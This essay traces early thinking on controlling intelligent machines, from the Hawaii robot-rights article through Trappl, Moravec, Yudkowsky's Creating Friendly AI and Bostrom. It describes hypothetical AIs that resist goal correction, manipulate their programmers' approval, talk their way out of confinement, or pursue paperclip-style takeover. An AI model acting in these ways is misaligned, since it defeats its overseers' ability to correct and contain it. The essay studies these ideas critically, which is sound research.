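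Freitas also collected American court cases involving autopilots. In 1975 a court held that a pilot's failure to use the autopilot on a landing might be evidence of carelessness. In 1981 another court inferred negligence partly from a pilot's switch to manual control in a crisis. These rulings may have been sensible for aircraft, but they show how the law can push people to hand control to a machine, since a pilot who overrides it and crashes may have to justify that decision in court.

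### Robot rights in the Hawaii courts

Phil McNally and Sohail Inayatullah were planners and futurists for the Hawaii Judiciary, the state's court system, whose planning program had included futures research for about five years. The staff forecast caseloads, studied the likely effects of new laws, and published a newsletter on emerging issues, which few decision-makers had noticed but which might become important. Robot rights was a long-term issue that continued to fascinate the two men, and the courts paid for them to spend a little time writing about it, even though the work had no immediate use.

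"The Rights of Robots: Technology, Culture and Law in the 21st Century" relies heavily on the legal scholar Christopher Stone. In *Should Trees Have Standing?* Stone proposed legal rights for natural objects. He argued that each extension of rights to a new group had seemed unthinkable beforehand because people mistook a legal convention for a fact of nature.

Stone argued that something holds legal rights if it can bring a case, through a guardian if necessary, if the court takes the injury to it into account, and if it benefits from the remedy. Suppose a landowner sues a factory for polluting a stream upstream of his land. The court compares the landowner's loss with the factory's value to the public, and may let the pollution continue. It doesn't count the damage to the stream. If the stream had rights, a guardian could sue for it, the court would have to consider that damage, and any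 money awarded would go towards repairing it. McNally and Inayatullah thought guardians might one day represent robots in the same way.

History supports Stone's claim that people have wrongly treated the denial of rights as natural. It does not show that robots qualify for rights, since many ideas that seem unthinkable turn out to be wrong. Legal rights are also weaker evidence of moral worth than the argument implies, because a corporation can own property and sue even though nobody thinks it suffers.

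McNally and Inayatullah thought that Western law would grant robots rights only once people saw them as rational individuals, but they found other traditions less demanding. The Indian philosopher P. R. Sarkar held that everything contains mind to some degree, and he expected technology to become a better carrier of mind. The article describes Buddhists as seeing all things as persons. For an American Indian view, in which the community includes animals, trees and rocks, McNally and Inayatullah relied on the writer Jamake Highwater. He was a poor source, because the journalist Jack Anderson had reported in 1984 that Highwater had invented his American Indian ancestry.

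On this view, robots should have rights because of what they are, whether or not they resemble people. But if everything has some degree of mind, so does a toaster, and McNally and Inayatullah don't explain how to determine how much consideration a particular machine deserves.

In "The Rights of Robots" (1988), Phil McNally and Sohail Inayatullah saw a strong possibility that robots would have rights within 25 to 50 years, between 2013 and 2038. They expected robots to gain rights only if this strengthened the capitalist system, most likely during a crisis, and not out of kindness. They also borrowed the political scientist Neal Milner's theory of how rights emerge. In his account, people first come to see the possible holder as rational, and somebody develops an ideology to justify the change. Institutions then change how they exercise authority, supporters organise, lawyers take cases,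 and eventually the government represents the new group.

By late 2026, about halfway through that period, the law still generally attributed harm done by a machine to a person or a company. But some of Milner's early stages had begun. Harris found that academic writing on the moral consideration of artificial entities had grown exponentially, and that the question had reached the media and legislative proposals. McNally and Inayatullah gave no probability and did not say which rights would count, so their forecast will be hard to score even in 2038.

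The later literature did not grow into a coordinated program either. According to Harris, researchers often seemed unaware of one another's work. Harris also searched the text of 270 publications and found Asimov's name in 71 and Wiener's in 10.

The article contains several ideas that an alignment researcher would recognise. McNally and Inayatullah wrote that a robot able to reprogram itself in response to its surroundings might commit crimes unrelated to its original programming. They expected robots to be highly intelligent but thought their morality would be in doubt, so they did not assume that a more intelligent machine would have better aims. They compared such a robot to a gifted child, "high in brain power and low in wisdom".

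McNally and Inayatullah even considered having programmers build something like Asimov's first law into a robot's memory and make the robot shut itself down if a conflict arose. They saw that this could fail, because a robot might have to choose between one person and many, or its shutdown might injure someone. They observed that such conflicts would test programmers, courts and robots, and went on to discuss how to hold a robot's trial. In a research program, someone would instead have proposed a better rule and looked for the flaw in that one.

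### The future of power

McNally and Inayatullah reported in their article that government officials questioned the credibility of an agency that paid for such research. Many futurists disliked it too, especially those concerned with the environment or with human values. They assumed that McNally and Inayatullah had overlooked how robots might destroy jobs, strengthen world capitalism and encourage people to think of the brain as just another computer.

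Ten years later, Inayatullah (1998), in *The Rights of Your Robots*, called it the most ridiculed thing he had written. Colleagues in Pakistan mocked him for worrying about the rights of robots when they lacked human and economic rights themselves. The futurist Hazel Henderson said she would be happy to join an online discussion group as long as nobody brought up robot rights. (Rakesh Kapoor made a similar objection about priorities in *Futures* in 2003.)

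The ridicule helps explain why few futurists followed them. Some of it was disbelief that intelligent machines were possible, but the objection about priorities applied either way. A futurist who proposed studying how to control such machines would have faced the same objection from colleagues concerned about street children.

Inayatullah answered that the real subject was "not the future of technology, but the future of power". He still expected robots to have legal rights, but he and McNally had written the article mainly to show that rights are conventions, and that people deny them to whoever seems different. He traced how excluded groups had won rights through revolts, including those of peasants against feudal lords, workers against owners, women against patriarchy and colonies against Europe. He saw the way people thought about robots as an example of how they treated other people,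 animals and civilisations.

This is a reasonable use of a thought experiment, but it assumes the robot is powerless. Inayatullah grouped robots with children, the environment and future generations, which cannot represent themselves. A machine more capable than its makers might not be powerless, and people might need protection from it.

Inayatullah's four scenarios leave this possibility out. In the "Artificial Society", machines work while people rest and play. They argue over the right to have children or to disconnect from the network, until the difference between humans and machines disappears, along with the idea of rights. In the "Communicative-Inclusive Society", people treat plants, animals and technology as partners in a dialogue. The third scenario continues present trends, and in the fourth, society collapses through natural disasters or a financial crash. He remarked that his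 friends the robots would probably be happy in the artificial world then under construction.

### Four layers of one claim

Inayatullah's reply is typical of critical futures studies, Richard Slaughter's school. Its members ask whose interests a picture of the future serves. They treat a forecast as something a person says in a particular time and place, and ask what makes it seem natural. *Critical Future Studies*, an essay in the journal *Culture Unbound* on a related approach, calls for the widest possible range of ideas about the future. It also warns, much as Robert Jungk and Johan Galtung had, that the powerful can colonise the future.

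In 1998 Inayatullah also published an article in *Futures* that set out causal layered analysis, the school's best-known method. The analyst examines a claim about the future at four levels, from the way people usually state it down to the stories that give it emotional force. One could apply the method to a claim based on the 1988 article, in which McNally and Inayatullah suggested that computers might run the courts within fifty years, with human judges needed mainly for appeals. A supporter of that idea might say, "Computers will decide most court cases faster and more fairly than judges do."

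| Layer | What it contains | The claim about courts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Litany | Headlines, figures and familiar complaints | Courts have too many cases, and computers will clear the backlog |
| System | Economic, political and social causes | Caseloads, budgets, the people who write the program and those who pay for it |
| Worldview | Assumptions that make the claim seem natural | A judge applies rules to facts and finds a winner |
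| Myth | Images and stories that people rarely state | Justice wears a blindfold, and a machine is the perfect blind judge |

At the system level, the analyst might find that cases are increasing because evictions are, so a faster court would mainly evict people faster. McNally and Inayatullah made another system-level point when they predicted that computers would at first shift power from judges to programmers.

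At the worldview level, the analyst looks for people who see the matter differently. In the Hawaiian practice of *hoʻoponopono*, family members meet to admit wrongs and forgive one another. Their aim is to repair a relationship, so a machine that decides more quickly who wins a dispute is of little use to them. At the level of myth, the analyst might replace the blindfolded judge with a canoe crew who have quarrelled in mid-ocean and still have to reach land together.

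The analyst then works back up from the new image, which suggests a court that mainly helps people settle disputes. Such a court needs mediators and perhaps a program that proposes terms. This is a different claim about the future, so a client who had considered only the first one now has a choice.

The method can reveal things that an engineer would miss. McNally and Inayatullah describe a design that the law professor Anthony D'Amato published in 1977. The computer receives the facts of many past cases, with each plaintiff's victory coded as +1 and each defendant's as −1. It uses regression, a statistical technique, to relate the facts to the results, and decides a new case according to whether it more closely resembles the cases plaintiffs won or those defendants won.

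Suppose the program handles disputes between landlords and tenants, and its engineer tests it on old cases it has not seen. It agrees with the judges 95% of the time. If those judges unfairly favoured landlords, the program does too, but the test cannot reveal this because it uses the judges' rulings as the correct answers. A critical futurist would find the problem quickly by asking whether landlords or tenants usually lost.

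An engineer could find a different fault that an analysis using the four layers would miss. Perhaps tenants in the old cases usually submitted shorter documents, and the program learned to count pages. A tenant with a strong case would then lose because she stated it briefly. The judges never ruled on length, the programmers did not intend the program to, and the landlords did not ask for it. Someone could discover the fault by examining the program, or by giving it the same case at two different lengths and comparing the results, but causal layered analysis includes no step for doing either.

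Critical futurists start with the people who make and promote a machine, so they ask who benefits before they ask how it behaves. This order is sensible for most technologies. Surveillance cameras and factory robots usually do roughly what their owners want, so the owners' interests explain much of the harm. But people can lose control of a machine without anyone benefiting. If the machine pursues a goal that no person chose, an analyst who looks for the group it serves may find none and conclude that there is no problem.

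A critical futurist could reply that somebody still benefits from the warning itself. Companies may want people to think their machines are immensely powerful, and researchers may want grants. These motives are a good reason to check the evidence for a warning, but they do not show that the warning is false.

### AI researchers on the same question

In the mid-1980s, a group of AI researchers considered the effects of intelligent machines. They could more reasonably have been expected to investigate how a program went wrong than futurists who worked on law and culture. Robert Trappl of the University of Vienna had become worried about where AI research was leading. The Austrian science ministry paid for a study, and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, hosted a three-day meeting near Vienna.

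Trappl invited only AI researchers, from countries including the United States, Japan, Hungary and the Soviet Union. He wanted them to identify potential damage in time to avoid it. He noted that some of his colleagues felt uncomfortably close to the position of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. He asked the researchers for their expectations for the next ten years and for more speculative views about the years after that.

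Trappl (1986), in *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, collected their papers and added his own list of the eight most important effects. He expected:

- less work, and different work
- new industries that trade in knowledge
- a wider or narrower gap between rich and poor countries
- weapons that are more efficient but also more vulnerable
- better computer surveillance
- the spread of computational ideas through biology and the social sciences
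- computers and robots with "individuality"
- drastic changes in how people understand themselves

The list does not include loss of control. Trappl did ask what would happen when people were confronted with a superior intelligence, but he meant how it would change their view of themselves.

Trappl came closest to the control problem when he discussed weapons. He wrote that nobody can remove every error from a very complicated program, and that in battle there would be too little time to correct an obviously wrong action. He cited the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who in 1980 had urged programmers not to use the Pentagon's new programming language, in its existing state, for nuclear power stations or missile defence. Wiener had the same worry about speed, but his bottle factory goes wrong when its program works exactly as written, while Trappl and Hoare were concerned with programs that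 contain mistakes.

Trappl's proposals were mainly diplomatic. He suggested that American and Soviet researchers could build a Russian–English translation program, a shared model of how each side used concepts, and an expert system to help leaders handle a crisis. He also thought AI researchers should consider a project's consequences before starting it and refuse some projects.

In her chapter of Trappl's book, the philosopher Margaret Boden worried about what people would believe about AI. They might come to see themselves as mere machines without moral responsibility, or grow lonely as they worked and shopped from home. They might also trust programs too much. She described a British television advertisement in which six rival computers supposedly received details of one another's performance and price, and all chose the same brand. All six were running the same program, which somebody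 had written to make the choice. Boden wanted people to understand that they could challenge a program's values as well as its data.

She also pointed out that even computer scientists did not fully understand some large programs. These programs might have taken years to write, and their programmers might since have retired or died. She asked for clearer documentation so that people could more easily check or change the programs.

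A computer scientist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had cheerfully told a BBC audience that future super-intelligent machines would worry about all the important problems for us and would find people boring. Boden considered such talk sensational and socially dangerous, partly because it played down human responsibility for what machines do. She was right that nothing in the laboratories of the 1980s justified his confidence. But she proposed educating the public, which would not affect how a super-intelligent machine behaved if somebody built one.

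Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at SRI International in California, argued from the strong assumption that AI could eventually do anything people can do. He wrote that many AI scientists believed it would surpass human mental abilities, "if not in twenty years, then surely in fifty", which meant between 2004 and 2034. His chapter is about what would then happen to employment.

Herbert Simon had argued that automation would raise wages. In his model, the cost of making one unit of output equals its price, which he set at 1:

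wt + (1 + r)c = 1

Here w is the hourly wage, t the hours of labour per unit, r the interest rate and c the capital needed per unit. Suppose capital and interest together cost 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for labour. If a unit takes two hours to make, the wage is 0.3 an hour. If better machines cut this to one hour and nothing else changes, the wage doubles to 0.6.

Nilsson replied that nothing guarantees a constant interest rate, and that the machines' owners might take the gain from their higher productivity. He concluded that most people would eventually have little paid work, and that this would be a blessing if they had another source of income. He discussed a plan by the roboticist James Albus for a national fund that would invest about $300 billion a year in automated industry and pay everyone a dividend.

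Nilsson also argued that society should start preparing immediately, although the technology might be a generation away, because technical progress was accelerating while economic institutions changed very slowly. He thought it might take one or two generations to agree on a new way to distribute income. The same reasoning supports early work on controlling machines, if that work is likely to take as long, but Nilsson applied it only to income. He called the coming machines "mechanical slaves", and his plan depends on them still working for their owners once they are more intelligent than those owners.

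## How machine alignment became a research question outside the profession, 1986 to 2005

In 1986, the year Trappl's book came out, Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, about molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. Drexler had studied engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He expected these machines, and AI systems able to design them, to be extremely useful and possibly fatal, and thought people should work out defences before anyone could build either. That year he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in California to prepare the public for nanotechnology.

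Drexler took a technology that did not yet exist, asked what the laws of physics would allow it to do, and treated its dangers as a present engineering problem. He did not work out how to control an intelligent machine, but over the next twenty years a small group of people came to take the same approach to machine intelligence.

### The people and the mailing list

| Person | Training | Where he argued | Main support |
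| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eric Drexler | Engineering | *Engines of Creation*, the Foresight Institute | The institute's members and donors |
| Hans Moravec | Robotics | *Mind Children* (1988) and later books | Carnegie Mellon University |
| Vernor Vinge | Mathematics | Novels and a 1993 essay | San Diego State University |
| Ray Kurzweil | Computer science | Popular books | His own technology companies |
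| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Self-taught | Mailing lists and websites | Donors to the Singularity Institute |
| Nick Bostrom | Philosophy, with some physics | Mailing lists and academic papers | Universities, then James Martin |

None of the six came to the subject through futures studies. Several met on a mailing list run by the Extropy Institute in California. The Extropians were libertarian transhumanists who wanted to use technology to overcome human limits such as disease, ageing and death. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) describes their discussions as "nerdy, lunatic, imaginative, thought-provoking" and reports that they favoured building artificial superintelligence to reach their goals.

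The World Future Society tried to stay neutral about the future, while the Extropians wanted a particular one and argued about how to get it. The Extropians had no client to satisfy and no journal editor to persuade, so they could spend years discussing a machine more intelligent than its makers. It also meant that nobody had to check their claims.

Vinge gave the people who took up the question outside the profession their main term, "the singularity." In *What is the Singularity?*, better known as *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He called this the singularity because he thought existing models of the world would break down at that point, so nobody could predict what came next.

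Vinge knew I. J. Good's argument and took loss of control seriously. He doubted that people could keep a superintelligent machine locked up. A machine that thought a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to think of helpful advice that would also set it free. But if nobody can foresee anything beyond the singularity, researchers have little to work on.

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to get people to examine Vinge's idea of the singularity carefully, complaining that conversations about it usually wandered too widely to test any one claim. He invited 34 people to comment for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and anyone could then join a two-week debate on the Extropian list.

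### From the retina to the brain

Moravec, a roboticist, wanted to know when computers would be powerful enough to match a person. In Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection:

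1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1,000 million instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's specialized chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS machine, about one-thirtieth of his figure for a whole brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, since Moravec had no separate measurement of how much of the brain chess uses.

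The largest supercomputers of 1998 could already run at a few million MIPS, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and Moravec did not expect anyone to spend that much to imitate one person. He therefore asked when a computer costing about $1,000 would be powerful enough, and predicted the 2020s. If $1,000 bought 100 MIPS in 1998, it would have to buy a million times as much, which takes about 20 doublings. That would happen by 2018 if computing power per dollar doubled every year, or by 2028 if it doubled every 18 months.

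This was a very good forecast of hardware. By the mid-2020s a graphics card costing one or two thousand dollars could do roughly that many simple operations a second. The forecast also gave people a reason to begin work, because the machines might arrive within their lifetimes. Muehlhauser knows of only three published forecasts of human-level AI by individuals between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated computing power, and two were Moravec's.

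The calculation does not show what goals the machine would have, and Moravec did not see this as an urgent gap. He thought of intelligent machines as humanity's children and was content for them to take over. Kurzweil drew similar curves in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), but expected people to move their own minds into computers. With these expectations, neither man needed a plan for keeping control of the machines.

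Their critics did not ask for such a plan either. *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?*, Gary Chapman's 1999 column in the Los Angeles Times, reports on a symposium at Indiana University that drew more than 300 people. Its organiser, Rob Kling, pointed out that companies build machines, and that they wanted robot arms and medical programs, not a general superintelligence. He also thought people had more trouble with stupid computers than with clever ones. His description of what companies wanted was fair in 1999, but by the 2020s they were spending enormous sums on general-purpose AI.

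Yudkowsky later divided thinking about the singularity into three schools, which GreaterWrong's *Singularity* lists as Kurzweil's accelerating change, Vinge's event horizon and Good's intelligence explosion. The differences matter for alignment because, if the first capable machine designs all the later ones, as Good argued, a great deal depends on how people build it. Someone who trusts Kurzweil's curves can wait for progress to continue, while someone who accepts Vinge's horizon cannot predict what comes after it.

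### Yudkowsky changes his aim

Eliezer Yudkowsky was born in 1979 and never attended college, according to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. At 17 he announced an essay to the Extropian list in a post archived as Yudkowsky (1996), *Sites*. The essay's "Interim Meaning Of Life" was to get to the singularity as fast as possible.

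Three years later, in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), Yudkowsky proposed to build a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person, redesign itself, and then use its improved intelligence to redesign itself again. He wanted this by 2010, preferably by 2005. Volunteers would write the basic software, and companies would adopt it because it made programming cheaper. He hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually pay for most of the work.

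He was in a hurry partly for safety reasons. He thought nanotechnology was the invention most likely to wipe out humanity, and that only a superhuman intelligence could prevent this, so the AI had to come first. He wrote that the AI would improve itself until it could "decide what to do next", but he did not explain why people should like its decision.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky traces the mistake to a philosophical blunder he made at sixteen about how morality works. The blunder led him to think that he could build a powerful self-improving machine and simply let it go. He writes that he did not admit there was a problem until he was twenty.

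The change was probably less sudden than that. He was already twenty when he released *The Plan to Singularity*, on 1 January 2000. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates his wider change of mind to 2000–2003, when he realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

In July 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Atkins. On its tax forms, the institute gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It was still trying to build the machine itself, and began developing a programming language for that work but abandoned the language in 2003.

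### *Creating Friendly AI*

While writing a design for an AI, Yudkowsky set out to add a short paper on making it friendly. In April 2001 he told the Extropian list that the addition had taken eight months and was more than twice as long as the rest of the design (Yudkowsky, 2001, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*).

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) begins by distinguishing caution in forecasting from caution in engineering. A planner who wants a cautious estimate of a toll bridge's revenue assumes that half the expected number of drivers will pay. A cautious engineer designing the bridge assumes that ten times the expected number will cross, mostly in heavy trucks. Yudkowsky thought futurists were cautious in the first way, while the designer of an AI had to be cautious in the second.

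| | Cautious forecast | Cautious design assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of self-improvement | Months or years, with human help | Hours or weeks, without it |
| Power of the AI | It has to cooperate with people | It is far more powerful than people |
| Correcting mistakes | Someone can always pull the plug | The first version has to work |

Cautious forecasts suited the companies that Andy Hines and Joseph Coates advised in the 1990s, but a designer who relied on those forecasts would have prepared only for a weak machine.

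Yudkowsky then divided the work into three parts. "Content" is what the machine should do, "acquisition" is how it learns this, and "structure" is what makes it want to learn. He considered structure the problem specific to friendly AI. Programmers would almost certainly make mistakes about content, so they needed a machine that would help correct them.

A machine with fixed goals would not help. Suppose an AI has three goals, and its programmers decide that the third was a mistake and try to remove that goal. If the AI stops them, its later version will pursue all three goals. If it lets them continue, its later version will pursue only two. The AI judges both futures by its current goals, so it stops them. It needs no anger, fear or wish to survive to do this, and it would do so even if it fully understood that the programmers regret the third goal.

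Norbert Wiener had warned that people might realize too late that they should interfere with a machine. In Yudkowsky's example, they realize in time, but the machine has a reason to resist correction. Researchers now call a machine's willingness to accept correction "corrigibility."

His remedy was to make the AI uncertain about its goals. It would treat them as guesses about what "friendly" means, and treat its programmers' comments as evidence. In one of his examples, the AI considers an action that is friendly in 90,000 of 100,000 possible worlds and unfriendly in the other 10,000. A programmer would wrongly call the action unfriendly in only 9 of the friendly worlds, and would notice the problem and object in 8,000 of the unfriendly ones. If the AI hears an objection, it must be in one of those 8,009 worlds. Its estimated probability that the action is unfriendly then rises from 10% to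 99.9%, which gives it a reason of its own to listen.

Yudkowsky also looked for ways this could fail. He describes a programmer who tells an AI to love its parents. The AI decides to turn the universe into copies of them, and refuses correction because this would mean fewer copies. The programmer then makes the AI's highest goal his own satisfaction with its goals, and it proposes to rewire his brain so that he is always satisfied. In a third version, the AI treats his words as evidence of what he would want if he were thinking clearly. It accepts his correction, but only after converting the Midwest into copies of the parents. Only the fourth version checks with him before it acts.

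McNally and Inayatullah had gone no further than observing that a built-in rule for robots could fail, while Yudkowsky changed the rule and looked for the next failure.

Yudkowsky had no system on which to test any of this, and the fourth version works in the story because he wrote it that way. He admitted that calling a number in the machine a probability does not make it one. If programmers' comments simply raise and lower the strength of a goal, the machine may learn to control the comments, much as John McCarthy's machine with a reward button might control its designer. But the argument about the three goals needs no experiment, so anyone in 2001 could check it and look for a design it didn't apply to.

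### Whose wishes

Three years later, Yudkowsky took up the question of what an AI should want in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He wrote it reluctantly, because he thought people enjoyed arguing about that question and neglected the harder one of how to make an AI want anything in particular. He compared them to revolutionaries who sit in cafés writing a constitution.

As an example of the harder question, he imagined an AI trained to make people smile. It might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces, because these would satisfy the goal it learned in training with fewer resources than happy people would. The programmers' good intentions would not affect the outcome.

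Yudkowsky used an example to explain what a machine should do if somebody could control its goals. A man called Fred wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands over box A has done what Fred said but hasn't helped him. Because Fred wants the diamond, there is a sense in which he wants box B, and Yudkowsky called what Fred wants in that sense his "volition".

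He proposed that the first superintelligence should work out the volition of humanity as a whole. It would ask what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", had become more like the people they wished to be, and had spent longer growing up together. It would act only where the answers agreed. He named three things that could make an answer unreliable:

- spread, when a person's future wishes are unpredictable
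- muddle, when they contradict one another
- distance, when the person as he is now would find it hard to understand them

The machine would need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled preference held by 60%. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to work out, the attempt was supposed to fail visibly, and the machine was supposed to shut down.

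Yudkowsky objected to the seemingly more direct approach of giving the machine a short list of good principles, because people care about hundreds of things. If 245 separate drives contributed to what people value and programmers copied only ten, the machine would have no reason to protect the other 235 and would sacrifice any of them for a small gain in the ten. For example, it might keep everyone safe by taking away their freedom. He also wanted a way out in case the programmers were wrong, and complained that he had seen no other proposal for AI morality that provided one.

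Yudkowsky shared Robert Jungk and Johan Galtung's worry about experts who choose the future for everyone else, and wrote that programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else. A futurist would probably have organised a workshop where people could discuss what they wanted, but he tried to specify a calculation because he expected to give the answer to a machine that would carry it out.

He failed to specify it. He wrote that the machine does "something complicated" at the step where the method should turn facts about Fred's brain into Fred's volition. He noted in the paper that part of it had become obsolete within two days, and that the problem might turn out to be impossible or badly defined. He also conceded that whoever chooses the starting procedure strongly influences the result, which a critical futurist would rightly have raised first.

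### Bostrom on first goals

Nick Bostrom brought the question into academic philosophy. He had studied philosophy and physics in Sweden and joined the Extropian list in 1996, while a graduate student in London. A year later he helped found the World Transhumanist Association, which was less libertarian and more academic than the Extropians. His dissertation was about a probability argument for how long humanity will last.

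Bostrom argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that choosing a superintelligence's first top-level goal would be extremely important, because the first superintelligence might be so capable that nobody could stop it, and because it would keep its goal. A machine whose goal is X has no reason to change that goal to Y if it expects the change to result in less of X.

A machine could have any goal. Bostrom's example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns first the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. A well-meaning team could build such a machine through a design mistake. He also warned of builders who make a machine serve only themselves, and of a future that looks good at first but has permanently lost something essential.

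Bostrom's argument about stability is the same as Yudkowsky's about the three goals, but he drew a different lesson. He found it reassuring that a machine that starts out friendly will try to stay friendly, and saw this as a good reason to give it one explicit top goal. That design is safe if the programmers get the goal right. Yudkowsky had concluded that a machine must not be certain of its goals, since it would defend a wrong one just as firmly, and his design is meant for the case in which the programmers get the goal wrong. Their disagreement about design was specific enough for other people to work on.

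Bostrom partly covered the second case too. He suggested that people unsure what to ask for could have the superintelligence estimate what they would choose after long and careful thought. Yudkowsky made a similar idea the centre of his proposal the following year.

Bostrom cited what he called preliminary experimental evidence for the danger that a machine could talk its way out of confinement. In two typed conversations in 2002, Yudkowsky had played an imprisoned AI, and both times the person guarding him agreed to let him out. This shows that one person can sometimes persuade another in a game, but two volunteers from Yudkowsky's own circle provide very little evidence about trained guards or real machines.

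Bostrom ended by recommending that people build superintelligence with great care, but as soon as possible. He reasoned that somebody would build it eventually, and that it could protect people from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive both dangers in turn. He did not allow for the fact that working out a superintelligence's goals might take longer than making it intelligent, in which case hurrying would be a mistake.

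### Ties to the profession and the money

The two worlds were never completely separate. F. M. Esfandiary, an Iranian-American novelist who taught courses on the future at the New School in New York in the 1960s, belonged to both. He later changed his name to FM-2030, after the year he would turn 100. His *Are You a Transhuman?* (1989) helped popularise the idea of the transhuman, which the Extropians took up. But he optimistically predicted long life and abundance, and left the question of how to control machines to others.

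Independent futurists also reached the profession's audience directly. In 2006, *The Futurist* published an article by Kurzweil on human and machine intelligence. John Smart's Acceleration Studies Foundation held conferences on accelerating change at Stanford University from 2003, and Smart later took a master's degree in futures studies. In 1998, the *International Journal of Futures Studies* published an early paper by Bostrom on the arrival of superintelligence, and in 2003 he wrote about machine intelligence for *Futures*. Yudkowsky asked for comments on *Creating Friendly AI* from "the academic and futurist communities". He may not have meant professional futurists, because on the mailing lists anyone who speculated about the future could be a futurist.

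Through these contacts, professional futurists could hear that superhuman machines were coming. They mostly heard Kurzweil's version, which was about growth curves, rather than the argument about the three goals.

Money for the new work was scarce. The Singularity Institute's 2004 newsletter, *The SIAI Voice*, sought major donors to match a $10,000 grant for Yudkowsky. The next year the institute raised funds with signed copies of Kurzweil's new book, according to its *Ray Kurzweil's The Singularity Is Near*. It asked for $200, which donors could pay in monthly installments of at least $30. The institute moved from the Atlanta area to California in February 2005. From that December the investor Peter Thiel matched other donors' gifts up to a total of $100,000. By July 2022 the institute, since renamed, had received more than $14.7 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy, according to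 EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

These early sums would hardly have paid for one of the Institute for the Future's larger studies, but they came from people who already thought the problem was important and did not expect a report they could use in their business. A self-taught writer with few expenses could work on one question for years with that money.

The largest contribution from a futurist was the money for the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford University in 2005. Khatchadourian reports that it came from James Martin, "a futurist and tech millionaire". Martin had made his fortune writing and consulting about computers, so he was more an independent futurist than a member of the profession. He funded an institute to study the long-term prospects of humanity, and Bostrom, as its director, chose to give AI a large place in it.

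### The charge of transhumanism

Muehlhauser also calls these people futurists. Of the 65 published forecasts of human-level AI that he sorted, 18 came from what he describes as a relatively tight-knit group that emerged in the 1990s and mostly met on mailing lists. Another 23 came from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012, so the group supplied 18 of the remaining 42, or 43%. (His four categories add up to 75, so the figure of 29 for "other" is probably a misprint for 19.)

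Contractors working with Yudkowsky's institute had assembled the collection, and they may simply have found the forecasts of people they knew. Muehlhauser, who directed the institute from 2011 to 2015, points out this bias himself. A reader who saw dozens of forecasts agree on a date should not have counted them as dozens of independent opinions, because people who thought alignment work was urgent had supplied many of them.

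Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, argues that AI safety grew out of transhumanism and made it respectable. In her account, transhumanists learned to stress the dangers of superintelligence while continuing to promote it, and they protected themselves from criticism by admitting the faults in advance. She cites a 2002 strategy document in which the transhumanist James Hughes advised the movement to focus on safe technology if it wanted public support.

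She is right about the origins. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both came from the Extropian list, and both still wanted somebody to build a superintelligence. She also quotes appeals from 2002 in which the Singularity Institute told donors that the singularity was the most effective way to do good with a given amount of money, and presented it as a direct solution to cancer, AIDS and hunger. The enthusiasm in those appeals is hard to distinguish from the kind that the work on safety was supposed to correct.

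The dates fit less well with the idea that transhumanists took up safety to change their image. Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001, before Hughes gave his advice, and most of the text is about goal systems and poorly suited to winning over the public. Transhumanists also had more reason than most people to worry about the machine's goals, because they expected somebody to build it. Yudkowsky's motives have no bearing on whether a machine with three fixed goals would let its programmers delete one of them.

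## The 2003 debate on machine intelligence in the journal Futures

In 2003 Nick Bostrom presented the case for intelligent machines to professional futurists. *Futures*, which had printed the articles on robot crime and robot rights, published his *When Machines Outsmart Humans* with five commentaries. His reply, *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, appeared in the next issue.

Bostrom had written the six-page article in 1999. He claimed that there was a substantial probability of machines outsmarting people within fifty years and that the consequences would be immense, so he wanted people in general, "and futurists in particular", to begin discussing real AI in earnest.

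Even a modest probability of an AGI catastrophe would justify some attention. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, compare the risk with that from asteroids. People generally think it worth studying how to prevent an impact that threatens civilisation, although even a high estimate puts the chance of one below 0.1% a century.

### The case for fifty years

Bostrom began with the AI field's long record of broken promises. He thought this was no reason to rule out human-level AI, and that assuming it was thousands of years away was at least as unwarranted as assuming it was close. In his view, anyone who described the world of 2050 without it was making a big assumption. This was a fair challenge to professional scenario writers, because leaving something out of every scenario amounts to forecasting that it won't happen.

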